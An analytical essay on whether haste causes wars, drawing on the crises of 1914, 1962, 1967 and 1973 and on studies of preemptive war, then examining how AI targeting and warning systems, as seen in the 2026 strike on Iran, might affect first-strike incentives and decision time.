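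It took little to set off this fear, as a footnote in *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) shows. When the Tsar approved the mobilisation of some army districts and the Black Sea fleet, he added "and Baltic" in his own hand, and none of his ministers pointed out that this threatened Germany. The Russian Baltic fleet was no match for the German navy, but the Kaiser calculated that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits at the mouth of the Baltic within 16 hours. He recalled Japan's surprise attack on Port Arthur in 1904 and insisted on bringing his own fleet home.

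Diplomacy could still have helped, but it started very late. When the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, he stopped assuming that the Russians were bluffing. At 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. The German ambassador delivered the message over breakfast to Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, and Oxford University Press (2014) describes Berchtold as "pale and silent". Berchtold then told the Russians he was willing to talk but would not drop any of his demands on Serbia. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but Russia had ordered general mobilisation the previous afternoon.

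It is hard to say whether these efforts could have worked. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to terms that would satisfy Austria-Hungary while leaving Serbia its sovereignty.

### Did the timetables decide?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed mobilisation plans for the First World War, which he claimed was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). Holsti's footnotes contain good evidence for this. The head of the Russian army's mobilisation section wrote that once the moment had been chosen, "there is no going back". When the Kaiser tried at the last minute to send the army only against Russia, Moltke told him this was impossible because nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

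Trachtenberg has disputed this account for decades. In an earlier article, *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, he argued that the political leaders understood where general mobilisation would lead and chose it anyway. In his 2017 forum essay, he adds that the Russians tried to keep even their first preparations secret, which they would hardly have done if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready.

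Sources disagree about whether Russia's civilian leaders knew that mobilisation meant war. According to a course handout from MIT, the Tsar and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently learned this only later in the crisis, and the generals may have talked them into the first steps. But the same handout quotes Sazonov as exclaiming, when he heard of the Austrian ultimatum on 24 July, that this was the European war. If he meant it, Russia prepared early because he thought war was coming, and its preparations then helped cause the war.

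Trachtenberg seems to have the stronger case about what leaders knew in the last days, but that doesn't rule out haste as a cause of the war. A minister who knows that mobilisation means war may still order it immediately because he expects to be worse off if he waits a day. Trachtenberg himself accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut off a political process that might otherwise have produced an agreement.

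Bethmann looked for a settlement only because Russia's military steps had convinced him that war was close. Those steps also gave Germany's generals a reason to abandon negotiations. So one can't assume that the negotiations would have gone ahead without the military pressure. More time would have helped only if the governments had used it, and for most of July they didn't use the time they had.

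Two other contributors to the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, reject much of this. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated settlement because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. If so, 1914 was a preventive war, at least for Germany, and the order of the mobilisations mattered much less than historians have supposed. Copeland also rejects Trachtenberg's claim that French and Russian leaders thought in similar terms. Trachtenberg's evidence includes a note from 6 August, after the war had begun, in which the French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation. Copeland thinks France and Russia mobilised only because they believed war was days away.

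The 1914 crisis is therefore weaker evidence than is usually thought. Haste did not create the quarrel, and some leaders may have wanted the war. But Russia and Germany both acted before the late peace efforts of 30 and 31 July could be tested, and each had a military reason to do so.

### October 1962

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His first inclination was to destroy them. In a recorded meeting that morning, he told his advisers that they were certainly going to take out the missiles. They had a conventional air strike in mind, which appealed to them mainly for its speed and surprise.

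President Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. Delay was militarily dangerous because the missiles would soon be ready to fire. According to *Coercive Diplomacy*, supporters of the air strike did not see how a blockade could put enough pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before then. Kennedy came to disagree because he believed that Khrushchev was rational and would change course if he had enough time.

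The president had a few days to think largely because Moscow did not know he had discovered the missiles. When he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House on 18 October, he did not reveal the discovery, as his brother Robert Kennedy recounts in *Thirteen Days* (1969). If the news had leaked that week, he would have had to respond in public almost at once.

On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine. In a television interview on 17 December, published by The American Presidency Project as *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), he said that some 15 people had argued over the decision for five or six days and had often changed their minds. If they had had to act on the Wednesday, within the first 24 hours, he said, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did."

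Kennedy was praising his own decision after it had succeeded, so his account deserves some suspicion, but the recording of 16 October supports it. So does his description in the interview of briefing members of Congress on the Monday. Several of them suggested a different course, and he thought they would have come round to his if they had gone through the same five days. He was guessing, and they may simply have been more hawkish. Still, several people who had just heard the news leaned towards something other than the blockade, as Kennedy had six days earlier.

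Kennedy also told the interviewers that the blockade was a minimum first step, and that he could still do something stronger if it failed. An air strike would have left him no milder option to try afterwards, and it might not have worked, since the air force could not promise to destroy every missile.

The Americans would also have attacked knowing little about what was on the island. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later listed the misjudgements on both sides in remarks that the Carnegie Endowment published as *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001). One was the American belief that the Soviets would never move nuclear warheads outside their own territory. But there were warheads in Cuba, including some for short-range weapons that could have been used against an invasion force.

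McNamara said that luck, rather than good management, had saved the world. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) similarly describes how historians now see the outcome as a dangerous draw, which took a last-minute compromise and good fortune as well as deliberation. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. An air strike on the Wednesday would have made this deal almost impossible, although the extra days did not guarantee it.

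### Holsti's comparison of time pressure

Holsti tried to measure what these stories suggest. He expected that as stress rises in a crisis, leaders talk more about time and think more about the immediate future. He also expected them to see fewer options for themselves while believing their enemies could still choose freely.

To test this on 1914, Holsti used content analysis, in which coders read documents and count particular kinds of statement by fixed rules. The documents were the published papers of the Austro-Hungarian, British, French, German and Russian governments. He divided the crisis into 12 periods with about the same amount of text in each, so that the last days would not dominate because officials were writing more. He ranked the periods by how often leaders treated time as a factor in their decisions, adjusting for the amount of text, and then compared the periods up to 28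 July with those from 29 July to 4 August.

In the last week, time became more prominent in the papers, and leaders increasingly described their own side as having no choice. Holsti checked whether they said such things for show, and found that the most private papers, which officials wrote only for each other, showed much the same pattern as the rest.

He later compared these results with October 1962. Kennedy and his advisers had felt pressed for time too, but they had tried to get more of it, both for themselves and for Khrushchev. The president agreed, for instance, to a British suggestion that the navy intercept ships closer to Cuba, so that Moscow would have longer to think before the first confrontation. (Historians have questioned whether the navy ever moved the line.)

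Holsti's figures show that leaders felt time running out, but not that this feeling caused the war. The most stressful week, the last of July 1914, was also the closest to the fighting, and officials would naturally mention deadlines more often as an invasion approached, whatever its cause. The 1962 crisis is a useful comparison because it was very stressful and did not end in war, but that makes only two cases. Holsti also had much less evidence for 1962, since the recordings of Kennedy's meetings were still secret.

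Holsti makes a point in a footnote that may be more useful than his statistics. No state in 1914 could cripple an enemy with a sudden blow, yet in the last week before the war leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could do so and intended to. He concluded that being able to wait safely is not enough to prevent war, because leaders must also believe that waiting is the better choice and that their rivals think so too.

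### June 1967

Israel had to make this judgement in the spring of 1967. In mid-May Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, on Israel's border, and expelled the United Nations force there. On 22 May its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to Asia and East Africa. Israel called up its reservists and sent its foreign minister, Abba Eban, to Paris, London and Washington.

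People with much the same facts disagreed about whether Egypt would attack. Many Israeli generals thought war was almost certain. American intelligence did not expect an attack, and President Lyndon Johnson told Eban so, adding that Israel would win easily if one came. The Israeli cabinet split evenly on the night of 27 May and decided to wait.

Waiting hurt Israel. The reservists were away from their farms and factories, which is the problem Schelling had seen in this kind of army. On 30 May Jordan joined Egypt in a defence pact, so Israel might have to fight on another front. Above all, Israel's plan depended on catching Egypt's aircraft on the ground, and the air force could not count on keeping the advantage of surprise indefinitely.

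Israel's attack surprised Egypt on the morning of Monday 5 June 1967, at the start of a war that lasted six days. By the end of that first day Israel had destroyed close to 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of them parked in the open, and had lost about 20 of its own.

Zakaria Mohieddin, the Egyptian vice-president, was due in Washington on the Wednesday, two days after the attack, to discuss the crisis. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, conceded in his memoirs that the talks might not have reopened the straits, but called success "a real possibility". Many Israelis feared that the diplomats would agree on a compromise that left the Egyptian army in Sinai. For them, such a deal might have been worse than failed talks, because it would have made a later attack much harder to justify.

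The 1967 case therefore supports both sides of the argument about haste. Striking first gave Israel an enormous advantage, and it did so before diplomatic efforts had ended. But Israel had already waited two weeks after the straits closed, and its attack still succeeded. During those weeks it could negotiate and still strike first. We can only guess whether it could have continued to do so until the end of the week, but nothing that happened on 5 June suggests that the Egyptians were about to put their aircraft out of reach.

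It is also unclear whether Egypt would have attacked. Menachem Begin, a minister in Israel's 1967 government, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. "We decided to attack him," he said. Begin still considered the war just, but his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Egypt was only hours from launching an offensive. According to other accounts, Egyptian commanders had planned an air attack for late May, but Nasser called it off. If Begin and these accounts are both right, Egypt was dangerous, but its president could still be persuaded to hold back.

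### October 1973

In 1973 Israel's leaders had a far better reason to strike first than in 1967, but they decided against it. Before dawn on 6 October, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported from London that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, probably at sunset. His source was an Egyptian with close ties to the presidency. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for full mobilisation and for permission to bomb Syria in the early afternoon.

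The prime minister, Golda Meir, met her advisers at about eight that morning. Some doubt remained because Israel had had false warnings before, but nobody could assume the attack wouldn't come. Diplomacy could do almost nothing by then. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had put out peace feelers over the previous two years with little result, and he and his Syrian allies had now decided to fight for the territory their countries had lost in 1967. Under the threshold model, the near certainty of war justified striking first.

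Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused the air strike. She reasoned that Israel might need help in the coming war and that nobody would give it if Israel had fired first. That morning she told the American ambassador that Israel would not preempt. The attack came at about two in the afternoon, earlier than the warning had predicted.

Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers and roughly a hundred aircraft in the war, but it would be unfair to blame these losses on the decision not to strike first. The proposed strike was aimed only at Syria, so it would not have stopped the Egyptian army from crossing the Suez Canal. Cloud over the front had reportedly forced the planners to switch targets from Syrian anti-aircraft missiles to airfields further back, and hitting those would have helped the troops under attack less. Israel's larger mistake was mobilising so late, which a few hours of bombing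 could not have corrected.

In return for not striking first, Israel got American support. An American airlift began on 14 October and eventually brought about 22,000 tons of equipment. Washington might still have sent the aid if Israel had attacked first, since it was also responding to a Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria. But American officials had warned Israel against striking, and they could hardly have ignored a strike.

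Waiting could not save the peace in 1973, so Meir gave up a modest military advantage to make clear who had started the war. A decision-support system that counted only aircraft and casualties would have ranked her choice below Elazar's proposal to strike first, and that ranking might well have been wrong.

### How rare is preemptive war?

These four crises can show how haste works, but not how often it causes wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter searched a standard list of 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 for those in which the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three, or about 4 per cent: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war of 1967. Even in these three he saw other motives. He thought that the political damage from striking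 first usually holds leaders back, which is also how Meir reasoned in 1973.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. But that figure includes preventive wars as well as pre-emptive ones, and haste matters little in preventive wars.

The broader idea that wars are more common when attackers have the advantage also has uneven support. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Fearon called the European evidence "decidedly mixed". He noted in the idea's favour that the great powers have not fought each other since acquiring nuclear weapons, and that states that share a border have fought far more often than states that don't.

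Reiter's count therefore seems to describe the past accurately, though each of the three cases is open to argument. If Copeland is right about Germany, 1914 should probably come off the list, and if Begin's account is right, perhaps 1967 should too.

A well-known reply to Reiter is that preemptive wars may be rare because leaders fear them and avoid the exposed positions that would invite a first strike. They protect their aircraft, keep their armies back from the border, and stay out of disputes that could quickly become dangerous. On this view, the low number of preemptive wars is weak evidence of how dangerous those situations are.

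Some evidence supports this. After 1967, Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft and a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles, and by 1973 Israel could not have repeated the attack of 5 June. But the reply is difficult to test, because it predicts the same small number of wars as we would see if first-strike advantages didn't matter much. Telling the two apart would require counting crises instead of wars, and comparing those in which both sides' forces were exposed with those in which they were not. Reiter's list can't be used for this because it contains only disputes that ended in fighting.

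Reiter also classifies each war by its main motive. As Game Theory 101 points out, a smaller first-strike advantage can still contribute to a war that began for other reasons. Reiter's three cases would not include such a war.

The rarity of these cases is also limited comfort when one of the three was the First World War, in which some nine million soldiers died. Holsti wrote that if only one crisis in ten turned out like 1914, a social scientist might reject his hypotheses, but nobody responsible for policy should feel complacent.

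The reply to Reiter explains how preemptive wars could be rare even if the pressure to strike first is sometimes strong. It doesn't show that the pressure is common, and his finding is still strong evidence against expecting most crises to end like July 1914. The reply also depends on leaders recognising that their forces are exposed and having time to protect them. Egypt learned how exposed its aircraft were when it lost them in 1967, and then needed years to build shelters.

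## Does AI make striking first more rewarding?

AI could make striking first more rewarding by finding and tracking forces that survive by moving or hiding. A state would then gain more by striking first and lose more by being struck first. But an attacker also has to reach what it has found, and the defender can take precautions. Shelters can protect forces even when their location is known, as Egypt's concrete shelters protected aircraft at its airbases in 1973.

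### Fleeting targets

A leader visiting a known office, a missile launcher on an open road and a warship in port may all be much harder to hit tomorrow. An attacker has a reason to hurry only if it can see them. Once surveillance shows that a target is within reach and roughly when it will leave, the attacker has a deadline for striking, even if diplomats are still negotiating.

Unlike the fear that Schelling described, this pressure exists even if the rival would never fire first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state's losses from a war are 40 if it starts while the target is in reach and 50 if it starts after the target has gone. If the target will stay in reach, the state can let talks run and strike just as well afterwards. If the target is about to leave, waiting is worthwhile only if the talks have more than a one-in-five chance of success.

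Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* why mobile launchers remain difficult to destroy even after an attacker finds them. The attacker has to follow many of them at once across a large country, send their positions to the forces that will strike them, and wait for the weapons to arrive. After 20 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 500 square kilometres if there are roads in every direction. AI helps with this only if a sensor keeps watching the launcher and somebody can correct the weapon's course in flight. A warship at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres during the hour-long flight of a cruise missile, though it has fewer places to hide.

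### The opening of the Iran war

The American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how a fleeting target can determine the timing of a first strike. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier, with Oman mediating. *Minister says significant progress in US–Iran negotiations* (2026), published by Oman's Foreign Ministry, announced that technical discussions would follow in Vienna the next week. But the Geneva round ended without a deal, and Iranian state television reported that Iran was determined to continue enriching uranium, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station.

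President Donald Trump's envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, called him from Geneva that day. They said the Iranians weren't willing to make a deal that would satisfy him, but offered to keep negotiating if he wanted diplomacy, according to Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026). More talks were scheduled, but the American negotiators expected little from them.

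*Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* (Banco, Slattery and Lubell, Reuters) reports that Trump had already approved the idea of attacking Iran but had not decided when. The original plan was for late March or early April. On 23 February Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told him that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet his top advisers in Tehran that Saturday. Israel and the United States moved the strikes forward when Israeli intelligence detected a meeting in the morning instead of the evening, according to *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle* (Landay, Stewart and colleagues, Reuters, 2026).

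Trump gave the order at 3:38 p.m. US eastern time on Friday, just after midnight in Tehran. Missiles hit Khamenei's compound at around 9:40 a.m. Tehran time, two hours and five minutes after the Israeli jets took off, according to The New York Times' *The C.I.A. Helped Pinpoint a Gathering of Iranian Leaders. Then Israel Struck*.

The attackers didn't want to wait because Khamenei might go underground. He had two bunkers that Israel's bombs couldn't reach, according to *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times investigation published in The Irish Times. American officials told Axios that Trump had avoided dwelling on Iran that week so that he wouldn't alarm Khamenei. A final public ultimatum would have been difficult because it, too, would have warned him.

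AI seems to have done much of the preparation. Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, and its algorithms built files on the bodyguards' addresses, working hours and routes, and on the officials they protected. The algorithms also automated much of the tracking of individuals. On the day, phone and camera data indicated that the meeting was on schedule, but the Americans had a human source who was "even more concrete", according to The Irish Times. Israeli doctrine also required two senior officers, working independently, to confirm that the target was there.

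The American Maven system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets in the wider campaign, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by The Decoder. These reports do not connect Maven to the strike on Khamenei, which Israel carried out. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the language model Claude as an add-on that makes Maven easier to operate but does not itself recommend targets.

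The United States and Israel chose this war. There was pressure on the timing of the opening attack, but that doesn't show that speed caused the war. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said afterwards that the operation "had to happen anyway" and was "a question of timing". An Israeli official told Axios that Trump had wanted to strike in early January. When leaders have already decided to fight, a fleeting target mostly determines which day they attack.

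Israel's defence ministry called the attack a "preemptive strike", as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Trump said he had believed Iran was going to attack first. That is hard to reconcile with a plan that would have left Iran alone for another month. But on 24 February Rubio told congressional leaders that Israel would probably attack with or without the United States, and that Iran would then retaliate against American targets, according to Banco and colleagues. The United States therefore had some reason to expect an Iranian attack, but that attack depended on Israel, its own ally, attacking first.

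Moving the date deprived the negotiators of about a month, including the meeting in Vienna. We can't know whether they would have used that time well. The envoys' pessimism suggests they might not have, though Oman said Iran was willing to make concessions.

The benefit is also uncertain. Khamenei died, but Iran's counterattacks killed at least 13 American service members, hit Gulf allies and closed a vital shipping route. His son Mojtaba, whom Reuters described as even more hostile to the United States, succeeded him. The CIA had warned before the attack that a hardliner would probably take over. Perhaps Iran would have fought more effectively with its old leadership alive. Still, the target was so tempting partly because it was about to disappear, which is little indication of how much destroying it would change the war.

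### A disabling opening blow

An attacker might gain much more by destroying so many weapons in the first hours that the other side can barely respond. It would need to know where hundreds of targets are at about the same time. A week-old target list will include empty hangars and ships that have sailed. Software can update the list shortly before the attack and match the remaining targets to the available weapons.

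Israel came close to such a blow in June 2025, when it attacked Iran in an earlier, 12-day war. It killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists and senior officers within minutes and blinded Iran's air defences with cyber attacks, drones and precision weapons. The Irish Times attributes this success to years of intelligence work, of which automated analysis was only a part.

The American opening assault in 2026 was larger. Central Command's Admiral Cooper described it as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After a strike, Maven can also review damage reports and produce a new target list in minutes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American officials value this because it keeps the enemy from rebuilding. However, quick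 retargeting is useful throughout a war, and a state that was struck first could use it too if enough of its weapons and communications survived. Quick retargeting increases the advantage of striking first only if the first strike deprives the other side of it.

A crisis over Taiwan could be more dangerous in this respect. Suppose China and the United States each had aircraft crowded onto a few airbases and ships in a few ports, all within range of the other's missiles. If each side could destroy most of the aircraft and ships it saw there, it would have a reason to fire before they dispersed. Dispersing them early could alarm the rival, as mobilisation did in 1914, and the rival would also see that its best opportunity to strike was about to pass.

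AI makes striking first more rewarding if planners previously lacked up-to-date information about where to aim, but it makes much less difference if they lacked missiles. A force with 500 missiles cannot destroy 5,000 targets at once, however quickly a computer lists them. An attacker may also use many munitions on a single site. Israel fired as many as 30 precision munitions at Khamenei's compound.

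Decoys can also reduce the gain. Suppose an attacker has 100 missiles that never miss, and the defender parks 100 aircraft among 100 decoys. An attacker who can't tell them apart will destroy about 50 aircraft. If software classifies both aircraft and decoys correctly nine times out of ten, it will label 90 aircraft and 10 decoys as real, so the same missiles will destroy 90 aircraft. AI could therefore increase the damage by 80 per cent. But if the defender then builds decoys that fool the software half the time, 50 decoys will look real alongside the 90 aircraft, and the same missiles will destroy only about 64 aircraft.

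AI can also help a defender's staff notice preparations for an attack, assign interceptors to incoming missiles and decide which aircraft should take off first. These improvements make waiting safer, but they don't always offset better attacks, because the defender can run out of interceptors and can't move its runways.

Planning staffs may also struggle to check such a large target list. Defense One argues that targeting in Iran moved faster than people could validate it. It cites the school in Minab, where the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently failed to notice that the school was separate from the neighbouring base. AI's role in that error is unconfirmed. Staff planning a disabling first strike would have to trust hundreds of database entries at once, with no earlier strikes to show which were out of date.

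Iran was much weaker than the countries attacking it and had lost many of its air defences the previous summer. It still hit back across the region. China or the United States would probably have far more left after a first strike, so an attacker planning to disable either would need much better results than the two allies achieved in Iran.

### Horowitz on hidden forces

Some states depend for their survival on a *second-strike force*, hidden weapons such as missile submarines or mobile launchers that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. These weapons are usually nuclear, but AI could help an enemy threaten them with conventional ones. Drones might follow launchers on land, and sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines. A government that feared losing its deterrent would be under pressure to use it early.

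Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that a state's response depends on how confident it is in its second-strike force. A confident state can wait for better information and has little reason to let an unreliable algorithm speed up its response. A state that thinks it could lose its forces in an hour may accept the algorithm's errors to respond faster. It might also launch on warning, before any missile has landed, or give its commanders advance permission to fire, known as *delegated firing authority*.

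He thinks the risk is greatest when a technology is new, because people then tend to trust it too much. After some failures they may trust it less than it deserves, and their expectations match what it can do only once they have more experience with it. If he is right, vulnerable states have the strongest motive to automate when they are most likely to misjudge the technology.

Horowitz gives the United States as an example of a confident state and suggests that North Korea might be more tempted to automate. Suppose North Korea had 20 nuclear launchers, and American forces had a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one with conventional weapons. If the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all 20 would be only 12 per cent, and two launchers would survive on average. At 95 per cent per launcher, the chance of complete success would be 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent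 it would be 82 per cent. (Real attempts would not be independent, since one good hiding method might save many launchers and one broken communications link might disable several.)

An American president would have good reason not to gamble on the 12 per cent. But the same figures could frighten North Korea's leaders, who would expect to be left with about two launchers, possibly out of contact with headquarters, while the enemy's tracking kept improving. They would have a motive to delegate authority or fire on warning even if the United States did not intend to attack.

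Horowitz explains why a confident state might keep its own procedures slow, but crisis stability depends on both states. If North Korea is more likely to fire by mistake, even a confident American government has more reason to strike first, as the steadier player did in Schelling's game. The American ability to track launchers would then make both countries less safe in a crisis, even though American procedures had not changed.

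The weaker state also has safer options than automation, such as adding launchers, digging tunnels and using decoys. If it has 40 launchers and each still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the probability of losing all of them falls to about 1.5 per cent. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make submarines easy to find, because small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and watching even the known chokepoints would take a very large number of sensors.

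He acknowledges that there is little evidence on his main claim. Russia complicates the claim because it has a large nuclear arsenal but has also shown interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. He attributes this interest to Russia's conventional military weakness relative to the United States. He also suggests that autocratic governments may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers. If North Korea automated its launch procedures, it would be hard to tell whether it did so because of American surveillance or because the regime feared its own officers.

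### Altmann and Sauer on autonomous swarms

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer gave an early version of the argument that autonomous weapons weaken crisis stability. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and wanted governments to ban such weapons before anyone deployed them.

Altmann and Sauer combined three points to explain why a state with autonomous swarms might attack first. Uncrewed weapons reduce the attacker's casualties, and therefore the political risk. Small drones can be cheap enough to throw away. A swarm is hard to stop because it can attack from many directions at once. As an example, they cited a 2016 American test in which fighter jets released a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones. Drones of this size could carry only a few hundred grams, but Altmann and Sauer thought that was enough to damage antennas,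 sensors and air intakes, or to kill political leaders.

Only the third point is really about striking first. A weapon that is cheap and puts no pilot at risk may tempt a government to use force, but it will be just as cheap and safe next week. The government has a reason to hurry only if the swarm can do serious damage before the other side responds and would do much less if launched later. Altmann and Sauer wrote that it was still unclear whether swarms or countermeasures would prevail, and mentioned lasers, microwaves, jammers, nets and trained birds of prey. Autonomy makes jamming the control link less effective, but a net can still catch an autonomous drone.

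They also worried that two swarms close together in a crisis could start fighting over a false alarm, a danger now called flash war. This could happen even if attackers have no general advantage over defenders, but only if each side expects to lose its swarm if its software delays firing. If a swarm can survive by scattering, its programmers can set it to scatter and hold its fire.

Altmann and Sauer thought that the possibility of a swarm attack disarming a side's nuclear forces could make both sides more nervous, even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work. Better defences help only if leaders trust them, and leaders may have no way to test them against the swarm they fear.

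Altmann and Sauer accepted that their mechanisms for escalation would not apply if one side had no autonomous weapons. Between such unequal powers, however, this removes only the danger of machines reacting to each other. Even without swarms of its own, North Korea could still worry about losing its launchers to American swarms.

### Lindsay's objection

These arguments assume that AI will work well against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Lindsay (2023) doubts this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Current AI fills in missing information from the data it has, so users need good data and clear judgement about what they want to achieve. Successful companies often have both, but in war enemies hide and deceive, conditions keep changing, and officials disagree about the purpose of the fighting. Before the decision to kill Khamenei, for example, Netanyahu argued that Iranians might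 rise up afterwards, while the CIA expected a hardliner to take over. Trump could not use targeting software to work out which outcome to plan for.

Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, that the enemy could make those assumptions wrong on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. He was writing about defence, but an attacker searching for launchers among decoys has the same problem.

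Lindsay also expects defenders to adapt using similar technology. A swarm might defeat a present-day infantry company, but armies facing swarms would change how they fight. In the First World War, both sides kept introducing new weapons and methods, and the result was years of stalemate. Lindsay expects AI to be most useful for routine work, including logistics and intelligence analysis. Much of what Maven does is intelligence analysis, so its heavy use in Iran does not clearly refute his view, although it shows that using AI for such work can greatly speed up bombing.

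Lindsay's objection is weaker for the first day of a war than for the months that follow. An attacker can spend years of peace collecting data and then choose when to use it, before the enemy has taken cover. "We knew Tehran like we know Jerusalem", an Israeli intelligence official told the Financial Times. Once the fighting starts, people change their routines, cameras and networks fail, and the old data becomes less useful. If AI targeting works best in the opening hours, the state that strikes first benefits most from it. The problems that lead Lindsay to doubt AI in a long war could then make it more dangerous in a crisis, because they reward striking first.

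Defenders have to adapt early to prevent this, since decoys and spare airfields are of little use if a government starts building them after the first strike. But attackers can't be sure that their first strike will be disabling, because the first day of war is also the first time they use their software against an enemy who is fully trying to defeat it.

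## Does AI give leaders more time to decide, or less?

A government that fears a disabling first strike has to recognise an attack and choose a response before the missiles land. AI can speed up recognition, which leaves more time to choose. But if the other side uses AI to attack faster, the government may have less time than it had before either side adopted AI.

### A ten-minute warning

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's sensors pick up a possible attack ten minutes before the missiles would land. Staff need six minutes to compare the radar tracks with other evidence, rule out known faults and brief the leader, who then has four minutes to decide. If software cuts that work to one minute, the leader has nine minutes to decide.

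Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that recognising a launch sooner could restore some of the decision time lost to faster missiles, and that a leader with more time is under less pressure to strike because of a false warning. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning, and expects hurried leaders to rely on the quick kind. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that giving leaders more time is a legitimate reason to use AI, even in nuclear warning systems.

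Now suppose the opponent's strike also gets faster, cutting the warning from ten minutes to four. After one minute of analysis, the leader has three minutes left to decide, one fewer than at the start.

| Who has AI | Warning | Analysis | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Defender only | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| Both sides | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
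| Attacker only | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | None |

The defender gains time only if the warning shrinks by less than the five minutes the software saved. The last row also shows why a government might buy the software even if it would prefer that nobody had it. Without the software, the missiles would land two minutes before the staff finished their analysis.

AI doesn't make a missile fly faster, so it may seem odd that it could shorten the warning. But much of the warning comes before launch, when trucks leave their garrisons, crews load weapons and radio traffic picks up. A staff that needs two days to prepare a strike will probably give away more of these signs than one that needs two hours. Planners can also use software to find routes around the defender's radars. Faster targeting could therefore cost the defender hours of early warning, while faster analysis gives back minutes. (The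 defender can use AI to watch the garrisons too, so the balance will differ from one pair of countries to another.)

The defender may not know how fast its opponent has become. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire. A government that wrongly believes it has only three minutes to decide will hurry as much as one that does.

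Even when the software saves time, the leader may not get to use that time. If staff used to present their recommendation after six minutes and now present it after one, others in the room may expect an answer by the second minute. Somebody has to decide beforehand that the extra minutes are for checking whether the alarm is real.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose that at a tense moment in a crisis there is a 5 per cent chance that an attack is under way. The warning system detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no attack. Over 2,000 such moments there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 90 of them. It would also give 95 false alarms in the 1,900 moments without an attack. Only 90 of the 185 alarms, or about 49 per cent, would be real.

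In the earlier model of one leader's choice, a leader with slower weapons had reason to strike first if the chance of attack was above 60 per cent. Faster weapons lowered that threshold to 33 per cent, so only a leader who had them would strike after this alarm. If leaders always struck after such an alarm, slightly more than half of their strikes would be responses to false alarms.

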